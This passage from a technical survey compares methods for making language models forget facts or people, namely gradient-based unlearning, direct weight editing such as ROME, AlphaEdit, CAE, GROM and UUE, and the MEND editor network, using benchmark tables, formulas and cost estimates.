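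They repeated the experiment on summaries of chat conversations but left MEND out because they could not design suitable new outputs. Unlike a positive label, a summary of a conversation has no obvious opposite. Gradient reversal and the unlearning layers don't need a replacement, because they only push the model away from the old summary. A developer could give MEND a refusal as the target, but that would teach the model to decline to summarize the conversation, which a retrained model would not do.

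### Refusals as edit targets

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li and colleagues tested five editing methods by using them to make models refuse to answer. They used 40 real-world facts that the models had learned in pretraining and 20 questions about invented business contracts, which they had taught the models by fine-tuning. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. Before unlearning, it was 0.82 to 0.86 on the real facts and 1.0 on the contracts.

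| Score on forgotten / retained questions | Real facts, Llama 2 7B | Real facts, Mistral 7B | Contracts, Llama 2 7B | Contracts, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
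| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit are strong methods for unlearning, especially for pretrained knowledge. The Llama 2 results support this, but on Mistral, gradient difference removed the real facts completely and kept more of the other facts than WISE did. It also did better than both editing methods on the contracts.

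AlphaEdit did even worse when Li and colleagues used it to remove 40 contract questions from Llama 2 instead of 20. The model's score on the retained contract questions fell to 0.01, compared with 0.80 for gradient difference. The model still scored 0.73 on real-world facts, so a test with only unrelated questions would have missed most of the damage. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit reduced the score on the facts it was meant to remove only to 0.52. Gradient difference left that score at 0.97, probably because its settings, which came from another paper, didn't suit the model.

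Rewording the questions brought some answers back. On Llama 2, scores on the forgotten real facts rose from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit, from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference, and from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE.

A model can score low without refusing properly. The model edited with AlphaEdit, for example, replied "204 years ago" when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Twenty people rated the replies that no longer contained the answer for trustworthiness and for how well they fit the question, both on a scale from 1 to 5. WISE averaged around 3 on both, DPO about 2.5, AlphaEdit about 2 and gradient difference about 1.6.

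To get better refusals, Li and colleagues had the model write its own target for each question, a refusal that mentioned the question's subject. This improved the fit of WISE's replies by 0.39 points and AlphaEdit's by 0.23, but WISE's trustworthiness fell by 0.23.

They also made ROME and MEMIT usable for longer lists. Since many questions can share one refusal, they joined every five questions into one long question, which reduced 80 edits to 16. They rated each method by taking its score on retained facts, subtracting its score on forgotten facts and adding 1, so a perfect result is 2. ROME reached 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, compared with 1.64 for AlphaEdit, 1.60 for gradient difference and 1.12 for DPO. The differences among the top four are too small to rank them. Merging might also help MEND with long lists, but nobody seems to have tested this.

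### Forgetting a whole person

*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) extends direct editing from single facts to all the information a model holds about a person. The method, CAE, collects facts about the person from Wikidata, turns them into prompts, rewords the prompts and selects a varied subset. About 70 prompts are enough.

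For each prompt $j$, CAE looks for a change $\delta_j$ to the model's internal state $h_j$ that makes it answer "unknown". Changes found separately can conflict, so Han and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each changed state toward the average of the earlier ones:

$$\lambda\left\|(h_j + \delta_j) - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=1}^{j-1}(h_k + \delta_k)\right\|^2.$$

A formula like MEMIT's then writes all the changes into the weights. Han and colleagues tested CAE on 100 of the famous people in RWKU, removing one at a time:

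| Score on the person / on neighboring facts | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.6 / 90.7 | 67.9 / 79.7 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 41.9 / 79.0 | 36.9 / 75.6 |
| NPO, all weights | 26.2 / 72.6 | 22.5 / 66.0 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 / 76.4 | 31.9 / 72.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 / 84.1 | 62.4 / 79.5 |
| CAE | 15.9 / 72.2 | 19.8 / 64.7 |

On Llama 3, CAE scored 10 points higher than NPO on forgetting and did almost the same damage to neighboring facts. On Llama 3.1, CAE scored less than 3 points higher and did slightly more damage. AlphaEdit preserved the neighboring facts best, but mostly because it removed so little.

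NPO also improves when its training simulates attacks on the model's internal activity. In a test of removing knowledge about ten people from Llama 3, one such version reduced the score on facts about them from 76.9 to 19.5 and the score on neighboring facts from 87.6 to 69.5. CAE reduced the same scores to 12.9 and 53.5, respectively. The gradient-based method left a little more knowledge about the people but did about half as much damage to neighboring facts.

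CAE's main advantages are that it needs fewer training examples and less graphics memory. Gradient-based training uses at least 300 examples per person, and fully fine-tuning the same model takes two 80-gigabyte graphics cards, whereas CAE runs on 40-gigabyte cards. CAE is weaker when a question avoids the person's name. Llama 3.1 still answered about 10 percent of simple questions correctly, compared with 23 percent of questions that used synonyms.

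Han and colleagues also removed five people one after another and report that the earlier ones stayed forgotten. But removing the first three, who included Bruce Lee and Jackie Chan, also lowered the score for the fourth, listed only as "Warren", from 0.85 to 0.26. They don't discuss this side effect. The fifth person's score hardly changed. The shared "unknown" target may have caused the drop in Warren's score.

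### Formulas that protect retained text

Two other methods from 2026 combine the speed of direct editing with the forget and retain sets of gradient-based unlearning. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, find a weight edit $P$ by minimizing

$$\frac{w_r}{r}\|PX_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|PX_f - D\|^2 + \mu\|P\|^2.$$

The columns of $X_r$ and $X_f$ are the layer's inputs for $r$ retained and $s$ forgotten tokens. The first term keeps the layer's output the same on retained text, and the second produces the desired changes $D$ on forgotten text. The weights $w_r$ and $w_f$ balance the two terms, and $\mu$ limits the size of the edit. The exact solution is one matrix formula, so GROM needs no gradients and takes seconds. Batorski and colleagues report that GROM is up to 180 times as fast as SimNPO, a variant of NPO.

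This is MALMEN's least-squares problem with added protection for retained inputs. MALMEN's editor network learns the desired changes, while GROM sets them by rule. For text, each change lowers the score of the token to be forgotten, in proportion to

$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{frequency in retained text}}{\text{frequency in forgotten text}}\right).$$

A common word such as "the" gets a value near 0, and a name that appears only in the forgotten text gets 1. A developer could combine the two methods by training an editor to produce $D$ and keeping GROM's formula.

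Batorski and colleagues also raise a durability problem that ordinary relearning tests miss. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. If fine-tuning hid knowledge by making very small changes to the weights, rounding can erase those changes and bring the knowledge back. They report that rounding restored much of what a gradient-based method had seemed to remove but did not reverse GROM's edits. The same test would be easy to run on an editor network.

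UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, protects retained text more strictly. Like AlphaEdit, it uses a matrix $N$ to project every edit onto a null space, which it finds from a layer's outputs on retained text. For each forgotten token with layer output $h$, UUE first finds a state $a$ that would make the old answer more likely, then pushes the layer's output toward $-a$. It therefore needs no replacement answer. With the outputs $h$ as the columns of $H_F$ and the states $a$ as the columns of $A_F$, the edit to a newly inserted layer is

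$$\Delta U = -(H_F + A_F)H_F^\top N\left(H_FH_F^\top N + \lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

The team used UUE to remove two of TOFU's invented authors from Llama 2 7B. The model's overlap with the original answers about those authors fell from 0.95 to 0.46, compared with 0.60 for NPO and 0.40 for a retrained model. Overlap on the retained authors was 0.91. The p-value for forget quality was 0.027, higher than any competing method's but still low enough to distinguish the model from a retrained one. When the team removed ten authors, the p-value was below one in ten million.

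UUE also reduced dangerous knowledge in Yi-34B, where accuracy fell from 75.3 to 45.2 percent on biology questions but only from 72.6 to 71.0 percent on general knowledge. On the smaller Zephyr-7B, general knowledge accuracy fell by 12 points. Some of UUE's sample answers are incoherent, such as "I can't reliably the birthplace." The inserted layers, like other adapters, are easy to remove from a model with public weights.

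### All three families on replaced facts

Comparisons that include an editor network, direct editing and fine-tuning exist mainly for replaced facts. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, tested single edits to GPT-J on questions that are more demanding than ordinary rewordings:

| GPT-J (%) | Fine-tuning one layer | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, with another name for the subject | 73.0 | 42.5 | 37.4 | 27.7 |
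| New fact, reversed question | 8.1 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| Consequence of the new fact | 1.3 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 52.7 |
| Other facts about the subject | 12.9 | 73.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| Neighboring facts, after a mention of the edit | 9.5 | 33.0 | 50.4 | 60.5 |
| Commonsense tasks | 49.6 | 48.9 | 52.1 | 74.6 |

MEND preserved other facts far better than fine-tuning did, but direct editing did better than MEND on every row except the first. MEND scored zero on reversed questions, which would be a serious weakness in removal because a reversed question could still reveal the deleted fact. Training MEND on reversed questions might help, as training on questions about consequences helped PropMEND.

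### When does training an editor pay off?

If an editor takes time $T$ to train, each edit with it takes $c_e$ and each edit with another method takes $c_o$, the editor saves time overall after

$$n = \frac{T}{c_o - c_e}$$

edits. Yao and colleagues needed over seven hours on three graphics cards to train MEND on zsRE, or at least 75,600 card-seconds. Ten edits on two cards then took 0.52 seconds with MEND, 58.9 with fine-tuning, 145.6 with MEMIT and 183.0 with ROME. Fine-tuning therefore costs about 11.8 card-seconds per edit and MEND 0.1, so it takes about 6,500 edits to repay the training. The number is about 2,600 compared with MEMIT and 2,100 compared with ROME.

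At 20 facts per person, 6,500 edits would cover about 325 people. ROME and MEMIT also take time to set up, because they need statistics about ordinary text that can take hours or days to compute. If that takes as long as training MEND, MEND takes less total time from the first edit.

An editor network takes longer to make up for its training time when a company collects requests into batches, because gradient-based unlearning can process a whole batch in one run. In Chen and Yang's smallest test on T5-base, MEND saved 1,166 seconds per batch compared with the unlearning layers. If its training had also taken seven hours, it would have needed 22 batches to save that much time, or almost two years of monthly batches. This is a rough estimate, because the seven hours come from a different model and different hardware. For the largest forget set on T5-3B, MEND was slower than the layers, so it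 would not make up for its training time after any number of batches.

*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) describes MEND as strictly tied to the weights it started from. A new base model therefore needs a new editor, which must make enough edits of its own to justify its training. A company that replaced its model every six months would need to make about 1,100 edits a month for MEND to be more efficient than fine-tuning.

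The new model may also have learned the deleted facts again, unless the company filtered its training data. Repeating 10,000 old deletions would take about 16 hours with fine-tuning and 51 hours with ROME. With MEND, it would take seven hours of training and nine minutes of editing. MEND would be even faster if it made all the deletions in a single batch, but almost none of its edits worked in the 10,000-edit test in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*.

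Shankar and colleagues note that MEND takes less compute than ROME and MEMIT for repeated edits but, like them, changes behavior without removing the underlying knowledge. Newer methods weaken even the compute advantage. UltraEdit and GROM need no trained editor, and GROM takes only seconds. If such a method takes ten seconds per batch, an editor can save at most ten seconds each time, so it would need more than 2,500 batches to make up for seven hours of training. A trained editor would then have to remove knowledge more precisely or more durably to be worth building.

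### The three families side by side

In the table, "untested" means that no published test on removal seems to exist.

| | Gradient-based unlearning | Direct editing | Editor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per request | Often minutes to hours for a batch | 15 to 18 seconds per fact with MEMIT or ROME on GPT-J; seconds for a batch with GROM | 0.05 seconds per fact with MEND on GPT-J; up to 3.4 hours for a large batch on T5-3B |
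| Up-front cost | Usually none | Hours to days of statistics for ROME and MEMIT; little for GROM | Over 7 hours for MEND on GPT-J, repeated for each base model |
| Data needed | Forget set and usually a retain set | A question and target per fact, or forget and retain text for GROM | Many example edits for training, then usually a target for each request |
| Locality | From slight damage to a ruined model | Better on unrelated facts than on close neighbors | Small losses on retained film reviews; close neighbors untested |
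| Paraphrases | Some forgotten answers return | AlphaEdit mostly holds, but CAE is weaker when the name is missing | 65 to 97 percent for MEND on replaced facts; untested for MEND on removal |
| Durability | Relearning reverses most methods, but the best resist some attacks | Old answers often remain inside the model; relearning from part of the forget set untested | Fine-tuning erodes MEND's edits; relearning untested for MEND and only weakly tested for R2F |
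| Quality of evidence | Many removal benchmarks, including relearning attacks | Several removal benchmarks, mostly short factual questions | One old test of MEND on film reviews and R2F's own benchmarks; otherwise mostly replaced facts |
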